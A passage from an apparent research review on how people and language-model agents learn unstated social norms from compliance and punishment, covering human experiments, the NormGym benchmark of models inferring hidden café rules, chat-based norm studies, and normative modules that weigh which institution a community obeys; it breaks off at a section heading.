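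Language models are not given a list of candidate norms. In NormGym, where newcomers see both compliance and public sanctions, Li and colleagues found that the models' beliefs barely improved after they saw compliant acts. In *Reading the Room*, newcomers copied members' harmless habits along with the enforced norm, though somewhat less when they paid attention to sanctions. This result is closer to that of the Bayesian learner, which inferred too many rules. Compliance evidently contains a lot of information about norms, since Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner found most of them from compliance alone. But to extract that information, a learner needs a good idea of what the others would have done without the norms.

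### Knowing a rule and wanting to follow it

Sanctions can provide both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply with it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not need them for either purpose, because their learner inferred norms from compliance and had a built-in motive to comply. They consider motivation less of a problem for machines than for people, since designers can often build this motive into machines.

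A built-in penalty for breaking norms works only in machines whose designers choose to include it. Other agents need punishment to give them a reason to comply. If the group punished one theft in ten, each punishment would have to remove more than 10 points to make a 1-point apple not worth stealing.

Because a norm-augmented Markov game represents beliefs and penalties separately, researchers could vary them independently. They could make some sanctions harmless but visible to everyone, and others painful but visible only to the target, then measure which ones sustained a norm as members came and went. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest several ways for agents to punish, including the zapping beam, taking apples from a thief in retaliation, and a further norm that obliges agents to punish violators. Newcomers would have to learn this last norm like any other obligation, and obligations were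 the hardest norms for their agents to pass on.

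## What people learn from seeing others punished

Neighbours may agree that loud music at night is wrong but disagree about whether to complain to the offender or to everyone else on the street. Psychologists call an informal rule about how to react to violations a metanorm. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn metanorms by watching others punish.

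In an online task, 314 adults in Quebec read about 17 everyday violations, such as somebody swearing at a children's daycare. They rated how inappropriate each one was and chose one of four reactions: doing nothing, talking negatively about the person to someone else, avoiding the person in future, or making a derogatory remark to them. They then read 22 new violations, guessed how an earlier participant had reacted to each, and saw the answer after each guess. The answers were real, but the researchers had selected them so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which was gossip for one group, exclusion for another and confrontation for the rest. Finally, everyone judged the original 17 violations again.

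At the start, participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time. The table shows the study's regression estimates of how much the odds of choosing each punishment over doing nothing rose between the two rounds.

| Punishment | Group that mostly saw it | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | × 2.6 | × 1.4, × 1.4 |
| Exclusion | × 2.4 | × 1.4, × 1.6 |
| Confrontation | × 1.8 | × 1.2, × 1.2 |

These increases started from a low base. In the gossip group, the estimated chance of gossiping about an average violation rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Gossip was the only behavior for which the rise was reliably larger than in both other groups.

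Participants had not seen anyone react to the 17 violations they judged at the end, so they could not have copied reactions to those specific acts. Désilets and colleagues conclude that people learned an abstract rule about how others around them punish. But the same four answers appeared throughout, and some participants may just have repeated the one they had seen most often. All three groups also saw mostly punishment. Without a group that saw mostly inaction, it is unclear how much of the general rise in punishing came from watching others and how much from answering the same questions twice.

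Ratings of the violations barely changed. They rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale when a participant had switched from doing nothing to punishing, but being in a harsher mood the second time would produce the same pattern. Most people already have firm opinions about violations such as swearing at a daycare, so participants seem to have learned how to enforce norms they already knew.

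### What a fine leaves unsaid

An unfamiliar norm is harder to learn from punishment alone. A player who contributes 8 of her 20 tokens and is then fined 6 knows that somebody was displeased, but not whether 10 would have been enough. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, compared such fines with explicit statements of what people should contribute.

In one experiment, 144 students in Valencia played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds, with 20 tokens per round. In rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could fine one another, and each token a player spent on a fine took three from the target. Another third could send free messages that said "One should contribute" a certain amount and gave one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. The remaining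 groups could do both.

| Average contribution | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 8.3 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Fines only | 6.3 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Both | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.1 |

Groups that could use both messages and fines contributed the most and fined far less, averaging 0.16 punishment points per member compared with 1.24 in groups that could only fine. As a result, they earned 31% more in rounds 11 to 20. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that messages establish the norm, while punishment keeps it prominent in people's minds and makes the consequences of breaking it more certain.

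However, the contributions do not show that messages and fines strengthen each other. Compared with the first ten rounds, contributions rose by 1.6 tokens with messages, 4.4 with fines and 6.2 with both, close to the sum of the separate gains. The sharp drop in fines is better evidence for combining them.

Players could see everyone's contributions but only the fines they received. If they had seen all the fines, they could have compared them with the contributions and estimated how much the group expected. The experiment therefore shows how little players learn from private fines, and public fines might have made the messages less necessary.

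Andrighetto and colleagues also simulated the game with agents that had two motives. One favoured whichever action had paid better. The other favoured contributing, and its strength depended on how prominent the norm seemed from what others did and communicated. The agents' contributions followed the same broad pattern as the students' but fell faster after round 20. This makes the explanation plausible, but the modellers decided in advance how much each kind of event would affect the norm's prominence, and a simpler model might fit just as well.

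### Seeing somebody else fined

In *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, Xiao and Houser (2006) varied only who learned about a fine. Groups of four students played 30 rounds of a public goods game with 10 experimental dollars each per round. In the punishment conditions, a computer checked half of the rounds and reduced the lowest contributor's earnings by at most 10%. When punishment was private, only that player learned of the fine. When it was public, the others also learned that a low contributor had been fined, and how much, but not who it was.

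The fine was too small to make free-riding unprofitable. If the other three players contributed everything, a player who contributed nothing earned 25 dollars before any fine and 23.75 on average after it, while a player who contributed everything earned 20.

Without punishment, contributions fell from about two thirds of the endowment to one third. With private punishment, they were lower than without punishment in every round and ended at one fifth. With public punishment, they were higher than without punishment in 26 of the 30 rounds and did not clearly decline until the last few. Players contributed their whole endowment 34% of the time without punishment, 3% with private punishment and 27% with public punishment.

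Xiao and Houser tested whether seeing other people's fines made players overestimate their own chance of being fined. They ran another private condition in which the computer checked every round and the players knew it. Contributions were nearly the same as in the first private condition, which makes this explanation less likely. The published version, *Punish in public* (2011), attributes the benefit to people being able to see low contributors punished.

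This effect of visibility is much larger than the one Vinitsky and colleagues found among their artificial agents, which still did better with private information about sanctions than with none. But each condition had only six groups. The players also knew the punishment rule from the start, so public fines could not teach them a new one, though the fines could remind them of a norm or reassure them that free-riders were sometimes punished.

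### Punishment as a message

A reinforcement learner treats a punishment as a loss to avoid, but people may treat it as a message about what they should have done. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to tell which of these a teacher intends.

An owner who wants her dog to follow a path to the house might give it a biscuit for each step in the right direction. The dog will learn the route and go inside if it takes the biscuits as a message, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will do better by walking back and forth along the path forever. An owner who expects the dog to maximise biscuits should stop rewarding the intermediate steps, or punish backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

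Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs, including some controlled by learning algorithms of each type. The algorithm that treated feedback as communication used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviours the teacher probably wanted, given the feedback so far. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as messages. This is evidence about how people teach, and only indirectly about how they learn.

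People also expect others to understand such messages. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), participants expected harmless punishments that communicated disapproval to work as well as harmful ones. The Valencia game suggests that this expectation is too optimistic when free-riding pays. In rounds 11 to 15, groups that could only send messages contributed about as much as groups that could also impose fines, but in rounds 16 to 20 they contributed significantly less.

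### Judging the punisher

An observer who treats punishment as a message also has to decide whether to trust the person sending it. Radkani and colleagues model this by assuming that observers have a rough theory of how an authority chooses between punishing harshly, punishing mildly and doing nothing. Leaving out some scaling constants, the value of each response to the authority is

*U* = *b* × *T* + *j* × *F* + *s* × *G*

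where *T* is the effect on the target, *F* is how well the severity fits the wrongness of the act, and *G* is the authority's own gain or loss. The weights describe the authority's motives: *b* is negative for someone biased against the target, *j* is concern for justice and *s* is selfishness. The authority usually picks the response with the highest value. An observer who sees the response works backwards with Bayes' rule and updates beliefs about the wrongness of the act and all three motives together.

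A simplified, invented example shows why observers can disagree. A fair authority punishes 80% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones. An authority biased against the target punishes 80% of both. The table gives four observers' beliefs before and after a single punishment.

| Observer | Act is wrong | Authority is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority, unsure about the act | 50% → 82% | 90% → 84% |
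| Distrusts the authority, unsure about the act | 50% → 52% | 10% → 6% |
| Thinks the act harmless, unsure about the authority | 10% → 16% | 50% → 18% |
| Thinks the act wrong, unsure about the authority | 90% → 94% | 50% → 48% |

Radkani and colleagues tested their model with American adults who read about invented societies. In one, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and may take away their "jats". When participants knew only that the authority cared about justice, they rated a punished act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than an unpunished one. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.7 points.

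Participants who thought the act was seriously wrong rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. Participants who thought it was harmless rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points less concerned with justice. In an earlier version of the experiment, Radkani and colleagues found that failing to punish a very harmful act changed opinions of the authority more than any punishment did. Observers can therefore learn about the authority, as well as the act, from a decision not to punish.

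Punishment by the target's ally was somewhat more convincing than punishment by a competitor, presumably because bias is an unlikely reason to punish a friend. After fitting the model to one study of 358 people, Radkani and colleagues used it to predict the results of two others. The model's predicted changes in judgments of wrongness correlated at 0.87 with the actual changes, compared with about 0.70 for models based on the harm to the target and the authority's gain or loss.

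Repeated public punishment did not always bring people's opinions closer together. In another study, participants read that an authority had harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days. Those who were at first unsure about daxing but confident in the authority ended up agreeing with those who already thought daxing wrong. Those who initially thought it harmless remained 2 points apart from the group that thought it wrong, and the two groups also came to differ by about 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. The CNM's classifiers could reach similar conclusions from a shared record because they had no earlier opinions about the behaviour or the punishers.

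These participants only reported their beliefs about imaginary authorities. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, asked whether a punisher's motives also affect what people do. In their game, one player chose between a project that paid all three players £8 and one that paid two of them £12 and the third £6. Before the choice, another player could attach a £2 fee to the unequal project, which each of the two who gained from it would pay. Even after the fee, the player choosing would earn £10 from the unequal project, £2 more than from the equal one.

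The fee looked self-serving when the player who set it was also the one the unequal project left out. In that case, it barely changed the share of players who chose the equal project, which was 47% without the fee and 48% with it. When the fee protected somebody else, the share rose from 39% to 55%. Self-serving fees also backfired more often, with 13% of players choosing the equal project only when there was no fee, compared with 4% when the fee protected somebody else.

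Participants who did not yet know their own role rated how appropriate each choice was on a five-point scale. They initially rated the equal project 1.75 points higher than the unequal one. A self-serving fee reduced that gap to 0.73 points, while a fee that protected somebody else barely changed it. A punishment can therefore make selfish behaviour seem more acceptable to people who were not its target.

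However, the two versions differed in who paid as well as in motive. The self-serving fee took £2 from an innocent third player and nothing from the player who imposed it, while the other fee took £2 from the player who imposed it instead. People may have objected to the unfair fee or respected the sacrifice, as well as judged whom the punisher wanted to help. The published version, *The motive matters* (2024), still emphasizes motives.

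Related experiments suggest that it matters whether the punisher profits. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that people who know an enforcer can profit from punishing no longer take punishment as a sign that somebody broke a norm. Rai (2022), in *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment*, found that a bonus for punishing unfair offers nearly halved people's willingness to do so, though large enough payments restored it. Participants also judged paid punishers to have worse characters. Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents were not reluctant to punish for points, but paying people to enforce a norm in the same way could reduce both the number of punishers and the credibility of their punishments.

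### When people punish the generous

Punishment sometimes discourages behaviour that helps the group. In *Antisocial Punishment across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game in 16 cities. Players in some cities, such as Boston and Melbourne, punished almost nobody but free-riders, while players in others, such as Muscat and Athens, also often punished people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. In those latter cities, the chance to punish did little to raise contributions.

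A learner that only counts punishments could draw the wrong conclusion from such a group. If half the players are generous and receive 60% of the punishments, a CNM classifier would mark generosity as disapproved. The label would be a fair warning that generous players risk punishment, but it would not establish that the group has a norm against generosity, because a few free-riders might be taking revenge on the people they suspect of having punished them.

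*Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, by Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis, links revenge to the suspicion that a punisher had a hidden motive. An observer who considers motives could give such revenge less weight when working out the norm, but would need to know who punished whom and what had happened between them before, and the CNM's public record includes neither.

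### A special faculty for norms?

Andrighetto and colleagues attribute their results to a "norm psychology", a set of mental mechanisms for detecting norms and tracking how much they matter. In an influential 2006 account, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that natural selection gave people two such mechanisms. One detects local norms and learns their content from other people. The other stores the norms and motivates people to comply with them and to punish violators.

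Heyes (2023) reviews the evidence for this view in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Every known culture has norms, though their content varies enormously. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up resources to punish an unfair division between other people. Adults cooperate and punish in anonymous games even when they will never meet the other players again.

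Heyes thinks more general abilities could explain this behaviour. She divides it into compliance, enforcement and commentary, meaning talk about what is appropriate or forbidden. On her account, compliance and enforcement rest partly on ordinary learning processes that people share with many animals. Through contact with people who already reason explicitly about norms, children then build the same ability from general reasoning and their understanding of other minds. This ability is specialised for norms, but culture has shaped it rather than genes. Heyes also objects that Sripada and Stich define norms as rules without explaining what a rule in the mind would be if it isn't a sentence.

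Monsó and Moore (2023) reply in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* that Heyes's own definition of norms is unclear. If copying others is enough, even fruit flies might count as having norms, since females come to prefer the type of male they have seen other females choose. If norms also require enforcement, chimpanzees are a doubtful case, because they looked longer at videos of a stranger killing an infant than at other aggression but, with one exception, did not seem upset. If norms require language, Heyes has ruled out animals by definition. She would also have to explain how people got from "I do not like your behaviour" to "Your behaviour is inappropriate" without already having the idea of a norm.

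The punishment experiments do not settle this disagreement. In Radkani and colleagues' model, observers reason back from a punishment to its causes, as people do with any purposeful action. This favours an explanation based on general abilities, but the model also assumes that observers understand what a proportionate punishment is, and that understanding could come from genes or upbringing.

Désilets and colleagues' procedure could provide a partial test. Researchers could show people what others chose where no norm applies, such as which dessert to order, and measure how far their own choices shifted. If these choices shifted as much as choices of punishment did, a general tendency to follow others would be enough to explain the result. A larger shift for punishment would suggest that people learn about norms in a special way, but researchers would need to study children raised in different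 cultures to find out where that ability comes from.

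## NormGym: language models as newcomers to a community with a hidden norm

In NormGym (November 2026), Li and colleagues put language models into simulated communities that enforce silly rules, so that the models cannot recall the norm from training data. The models have to infer it from what members do and who gets punished.

Li and colleagues call this ability normative competence, a term they take from Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. By that definition, a competent agent detects sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them, and adjusts both its own compliance and what it punishes in others. NormGym does not cover punishment of others, because the newcomer can only move or wait.

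### A café with a secret rule

The models learn in a café on a grid of 11 by 15 squares. Each episode has six to ten agents, who wear orange, green or blue to show their social group. Each agent has two goals to reach in sequence, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door, and new agents replace those that finish. A language model controls the newcomer, and route-planning programs control everyone else. All but one of these programs know the norm and follow it. The other ignores the norm and takes the shortest route, so that the newcomer has violations to learn from.

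When an agent breaks the norm, it loses 20 points and a red cross appears on it for one step, where the other agents can see it. Each goal earns 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task. The game marks every violation automatically, so no agent in the café has to decide whether to punish, and there are no second-order free-riders whose failure to punish could mislead the newcomer. The instructions also explain what a red cross means, so the model doesn't have to work out that it signals disapproval.

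The 50 norms fall into four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue one step to the left of the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

Many of the norms produce patterns that an observer could spot without seeing any punishment. Under the even-turns rule, for instance, nearly everybody stands still on every second turn.

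The model has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it receives a picture of the café and a text listing everyone's position. It replies with its reasoning, a move, its best guess at the norm in plain words, and a number for how confident it is. Li and colleagues call the guess the model's belief. After the last step, they freeze the belief and give it to the model for three new episodes in the café and three in another layout, such as a bank or a library.

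These test episodes are designed so that the shortest route breaks the norm. If the norm forbids leaving by the bottom door, for example, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right, where the bottom door is the nearest exit. A planning program that doesn't know the norm completes every task but breaks the norm in every episode. The main measure, joint success, is the share of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

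### Half the norms, at best

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with joint success in 55.3% of the café episodes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came next.

| Joint success in the café (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
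| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. Most of what the models did learn carried over to the other layouts, where Opus 5 scored 51.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7% and Gemini 16.7%.

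The ranking of the top two models is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each model learned each norm only once, and all three café episodes for a norm used the same belief, so each model had closer to 50 independent attempts than 150. An overall gap of 11 points could well be luck. The gap on queueing norms, 66.7% against 20.8%, is harder to attribute to luck.

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%, but this is weak evidence about their ability to learn norms, because they also struggled with the tasks. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, reached only 3% of its goals. The weaker models also got in the other agents' way, which slowed them in reaching their goals. Because the norms are arbitrary, this disruption is the closest NormGym comes to measuring whether a newcomer helps or harms cooperation.

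Reinforcement learning did little better. Li and colleagues trained a separate agent from scratch for each norm, for a million steps. Without penalties, the simpler of two designs reached every goal in the café, but its joint success rate was only 6.7%. With penalties for violations and collisions, joint success rose only to 8.0%, while the share of goals it reached fell to 10.7%. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of episodes it only waited. It had apparently learned that moving was risky, but not which moves to avoid.

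The human figure of 88.0% reflects only the best result on each norm. Fifty people each played two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm, whereas each model had only one attempt. Reporting the best result is enough for Li and colleagues' purpose, which was to check that people could solve the tasks, but it does not show how well a typical person does. If everybody had the same 41% chance of mastering any norm, at least one of four people would succeed on 88% of norms, because 1 − 0.59⁴ is 0.88. A typical person could therefore have done worse than Opus 5, or much better.

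### Learning mostly from their own mistakes

To see what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how well each model's belief at every step matched the real norm, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored its own beliefs. Thirty people checked a sample of the scores, agreeing with 70% and disagreeing with 14%.

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps, then levelled off well below a perfect score, even though the models kept breaking norms and being penalised. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violation, less after it saw another agent's, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour.

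In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. The model kept its belief until step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

The game marks every violation, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute that belief. The model could not verify that every violation was marked, but it should have dropped the belief even on the assumption that the community overlooked nine violations in ten. Under that assumption, the probability of 173 violations in a row going unpunished is 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million.

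Public sanctions helped the CNM agents, but these language models learned much less from what happened to others than from their own penalties. In the café this does not lower their scores, because violations during the 200 learning steps do not count. In a real community, a newcomer who had to break each rule to learn it might soon become unwelcome.

Some of the difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. According to the appendix, the text that accompanies each picture includes any penalty the model itself has received, and the model's memory covers its ten latest steps and up to five older ones on which it was penalised. Another agent's penalty appears only as a red cross in the picture, for one step. The memory lists where the other agents stood but not whether anybody punished them, so the evidence is lost unless the model mentions it in its reasoning or includes it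 in its belief. The paper's main text, however, describes a fuller record that includes every agent's sanctions. Adding everyone's penalties to the text and the memory would show how much this matters.

The averages also compare moments that differ in other ways. A model breaks a norm mostly when its belief is wrong and so has the most room to improve, whereas other agents break the norm whether or not the model has already worked it out. Compliant moves happen at almost every step, so even if a model learned a lot from them over 200 steps, the average gain after each one would be tiny. These differences cannot explain the 173 ignored moves, but the gaps in the text and memory might.

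People say they learn differently. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or about equally on others' violations and their own. Li and colleagues did not track participants' beliefs step by step, so it is unclear whether participants learned the way they described.

### Extra rules and irrelevant habits

A newcomer could also follow a norm without understanding it, by copying everyone else. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded in every episode and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. In some runs the other agents all left by the same door, and in others they all waited after every move.

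The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. It did worse on the two that forbid a particular door. In one of these, it took the others' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. The test therefore rules out plain copying as the main explanation for the model's successes here. But the test covers only norms the model had already mastered, and none were about queueing, where the model was weakest. Models in *Reading the Room* copied irrelevant habits much more readily.

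The models also invented extra rules when nobody had planted a misleading habit. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the real norm and another 29% only restated the task. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner had a similar weakness.

Opus 5 still got the highest score. An agent that avoids acceptable squares succeeds if it reaches both goals within 100 steps, though people in a real café might find its detours odd.

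### Training the skill directly

If models neglect evidence from others, they might improve with practice at using it. Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on exercises built from 33 of the norms, separately for each family. They then tested it on the other 17.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after (%) | Joint success in NormGym afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
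| Pick the real norm from a list | 16.6 → 47.0 | 3.9 |
| Choose an efficient move that the norm allows | 26.0 → 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4 → 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Choose moves and judge others | 39.7 → 70.2 | 13.7 |

The model's joint success rate was 0.0% before training and at best 13.7% afterwards, or seven of 51 episodes. Training also made the model better at reaching its goals, so some of the gain may be unrelated to norms. Even after training, its beliefs barely changed when it saw what other agents did or what happened to them.

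The third exercise gives the most puzzling result. With practice, the model could judge other agents' moves correctly about 80% of the time under norms it had not trained on, but this did not help it in the café. One reason is that judging moves gave it no practice at getting around, and it reached no more goals than before. Another may be that in the exercise the model received a specific question and a history of the sanctions so far, while a newcomer in the café has to collect that history and think of the question itself. A larger model might connect the two tasks more easily, and Li and colleagues note that they trained only a small one.

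### Messier communities and newer models

NormGym is an unusually simple setting for learning a norm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its norms never change, that its sanctions are immediate and error-free, and that its members follow scripts. There is also only one norm to learn. Models whose beliefs settle within 50 steps would probably struggle if the norm changed halfway through.

Two studies used group chats, a less controlled setting than NormGym. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed a model among three or four chat members, played by another language model, who followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it. One group, for example, met bad news with dark jokes and disliked sympathy. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its tone within three turns 84.3% of the time, while four open models did so between 58% and 72% of the time.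 Across all the models, direct complaints prompted a correction 80.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for mocking parody. Recognising disapproval is evidently difficult in itself, and NormGym's instructions remove that difficulty. A model may also apologise without knowing what it did wrong.

Evidence from other members had a weaker effect. Jacniacki and Bilski compared how often the others had demonstrated the norm before the newcomer first broke it with how much of the newcomer's later behaviour broke it again. More demonstrations went with fewer later breaches for Opus 4.7 (a correlation of −0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), but not for the open models. Even for Opus 4.7, the demonstrations may not be the cause, because a model that breaks a norm late may have found that norm easier to follow.

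In the other study, *LoSoNA*, nobody is punished. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed models a chat whose members followed an unstated norm, then had the models write the next message. They chose 38 scenarios in which an ordinary polite answer would usually break the norm. Claude Fable 5 complied in 47.4% of them, and in 81.6% when the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, although another version of the same model marked the answers. GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed.

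So some models can learn a good deal from compliant behaviour alone. The hint cannot fully explain this, because NormGym's instructions also tell models to look for a norm. Two other differences between the chats and the café probably help. The evidence in the chats is all in writing, and the norms, such as answering briefly or playing down praise, are ones a model has encountered many times before. The model only has to recognise which norm applies, whereas in the café it may have to come up with the idea of a zigzag queue.

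The models that Li and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest, and NormGym scores for their successors do not seem to be public. The closest evidence is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special setup. So newer models would probably find more of NormGym's hidden norms.

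These scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that manages what a model sees and remembers. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. A better memory might raise scores in the café just as sharply. But a model can solve these puzzles by trying things and seeing what happens, which is how the models in NormGym already learned best. High scores on the puzzles are therefore little evidence that a model has become better at learning from other people's punishments.

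## Agents with a separate component for norms

The models in NormGym's café learned far more from their own penalties than from anyone else's. One possible remedy is a normative module, a separate component that infers the group's norms and adjusts the agent's behaviour to fit them. The CNM's classifier did part of this for reinforcement learners. Two studies co-written by Gillian Hadfield extend the idea to language models. In 2024, Sarkar and colleagues had an agent work out which of several chieftains a village obeyed. In *Reading the Room*, from October 2026, Andrea Wynn and colleagues had agents work out an unstated rule about how to write messages.

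### A second game about what to punish

Sarkar and colleagues treat the choice of what to punish as a game in its own right. The players have an ordinary game, such as the token game, in which somebody can gain by not cooperating. Alongside it they play a "sanction game". Each player picks a classification, a rule that sorts behaviour into cooperative and uncooperative, and imposes a loss on anyone whose behaviour it marks as uncooperative. A player's final payoff is

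*u*′ = *u* − *v*

where *u* is the payoff from the ordinary game and *v* is the loss from the others' sanctions. Sanctions resolve the dilemma when the tempting choice beats cooperation in *u* but not in *u*′.

In the token game, if all three other players classify keeping one's tokens as uncooperative, *v* is 18 for a free-rider, which is enough to deter her. If one of them classifies it as acceptable, *v* is 12, and free-riding leaves her no worse off than contributing.

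The players therefore have to agree on a classification, and many different ones would work. Following Hadfield and Weingast, Sarkar and colleagues give the job of choosing to an institution that announces which behaviour deserves punishment, such as a chief or a court. Its announcement coordinates punishers much as a traffic light coordinates drivers. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by ignoring the shared signal as long as everyone else follows it. For a player choosing a classification, the condition is

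*E*[*v*(*C*, others follow *C*)] < *E*[*v*(*C*′, others follow *C*)]

where *C* is the institution's classification, *C*′ is any other, and *E* stands for the average over the announcements the institution might make. If the chief has called for apples, for example, the other villagers will scold anyone who scolds an apple picker. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, which would be correct if *v* were a gain rather than a loss.)

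An announcement has this effect only if the group acts on it. A newcomer who hears three chiefs give different orders has to find out which chief the others obey.

### Finding out which chieftain counts

The normative module queries a language model about whether the community would criticise an action and whether each institution would. The agent gives more influence to institutions whose verdicts match the community's. It sets that influence with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994.

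In a simple version, every institution starts with a weight of 1, and its weight halves each time its verdict fails to predict what the group punishes. Suppose a village has two chieftains, Ada and Bruno, and the newcomer watches five harvests. Ada's verdicts match the villagers' criticism all five times, so her weight stays at 1. Bruno's match twice, so his weight halves three times, to 1/8. The next time they disagree, Ada's verdict counts eight times as much as Bruno's.

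With this method, the newcomer learns quickly even when there are many chieftains. Whenever the weighted vote is wrong, the chieftains who were wrong hold at least half of the total weight. Their weights are halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. With five chieftains, the total starts at 5. If one of them is always right, that chieftain keeps a weight of 1, so the total never falls below 1. Six mistakes would bring it down to 0.89 or less, so the newcomer can make at most five.

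The method also tolerates some unreliable punishment. If Ada's verdicts match the villagers' criticism in eight cases out of ten and Bruno's match in four, their weights end at 1/4 and 1/64, so Ada's verdict counts sixteen times as much as Bruno's.

An institution also makes each sanction more informative, which matters when sanctions are scarce. When somebody is punished for picking plums, a classifier like the CNM's learns about picking plums. This newcomer learns whom to believe, and can then follow Ada's rulings on behaviour nobody has tried yet. But the newcomer learns nothing when all the chieftains agree. A lone chieftain would also win every vote, however small his weight, so the agent also needs its own prediction of what the community will criticise.

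### Fruit picking in Skymeadow

Sarkar and colleagues tested the module in Skymeadow, a simulated village where agents can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At each step, one or more chieftains announce a fruit, and the villagers then talk and harvest. Verbal criticism is the only sanction. The newcomer runs on GPT-4, a model far weaker than current ones, while the other villagers follow fixed policies. The newcomer is instructed to be a good citizen and told that the village does better if everyone harvests the same fruit.

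In the first experiment, a single chieftain calls for apples, but the villagers all harvest something else and criticise anyone who obeys him. With only one other villager, the newcomer with a module still picked apples, more often when there were more kinds of fruit. With five other villagers, it almost stopped picking them. A newcomer without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism.

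The second experiment had several chieftains, and all the villagers obeyed the one who called for apples. In every setting, at least 90% of the harvests by the newcomer with a module were apples. The newcomer without one often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

These results come from three trials per setting and do not show that the newcomer learned anything about chieftains. In both experiments, it could have done equally well by picking whatever its neighbours picked. Researchers could test which it did by having the obeyed chieftain switch from apples to plums. A newcomer that knew whom to obey would pick plums that same day, while one that copied its neighbours would have to see their harvest first. In the published transcripts, Chieftain Ophilia always asks for apples.

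The content of criticism in the transcripts can also be misleading. The villagers cite "diversity in our harvest" when they object to Ophilia's orders, but nearly all of them pick bananas. A newcomer who took their objection literally would plant a bit of everything and break the norm.

The experiments measure whether the newcomer fits in rather than whether the village gains, because the advantage of a single crop exists only in the agents' instructions. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge they did not look closely at what motivates agents to enforce or comply.

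### A debate with an entry rule

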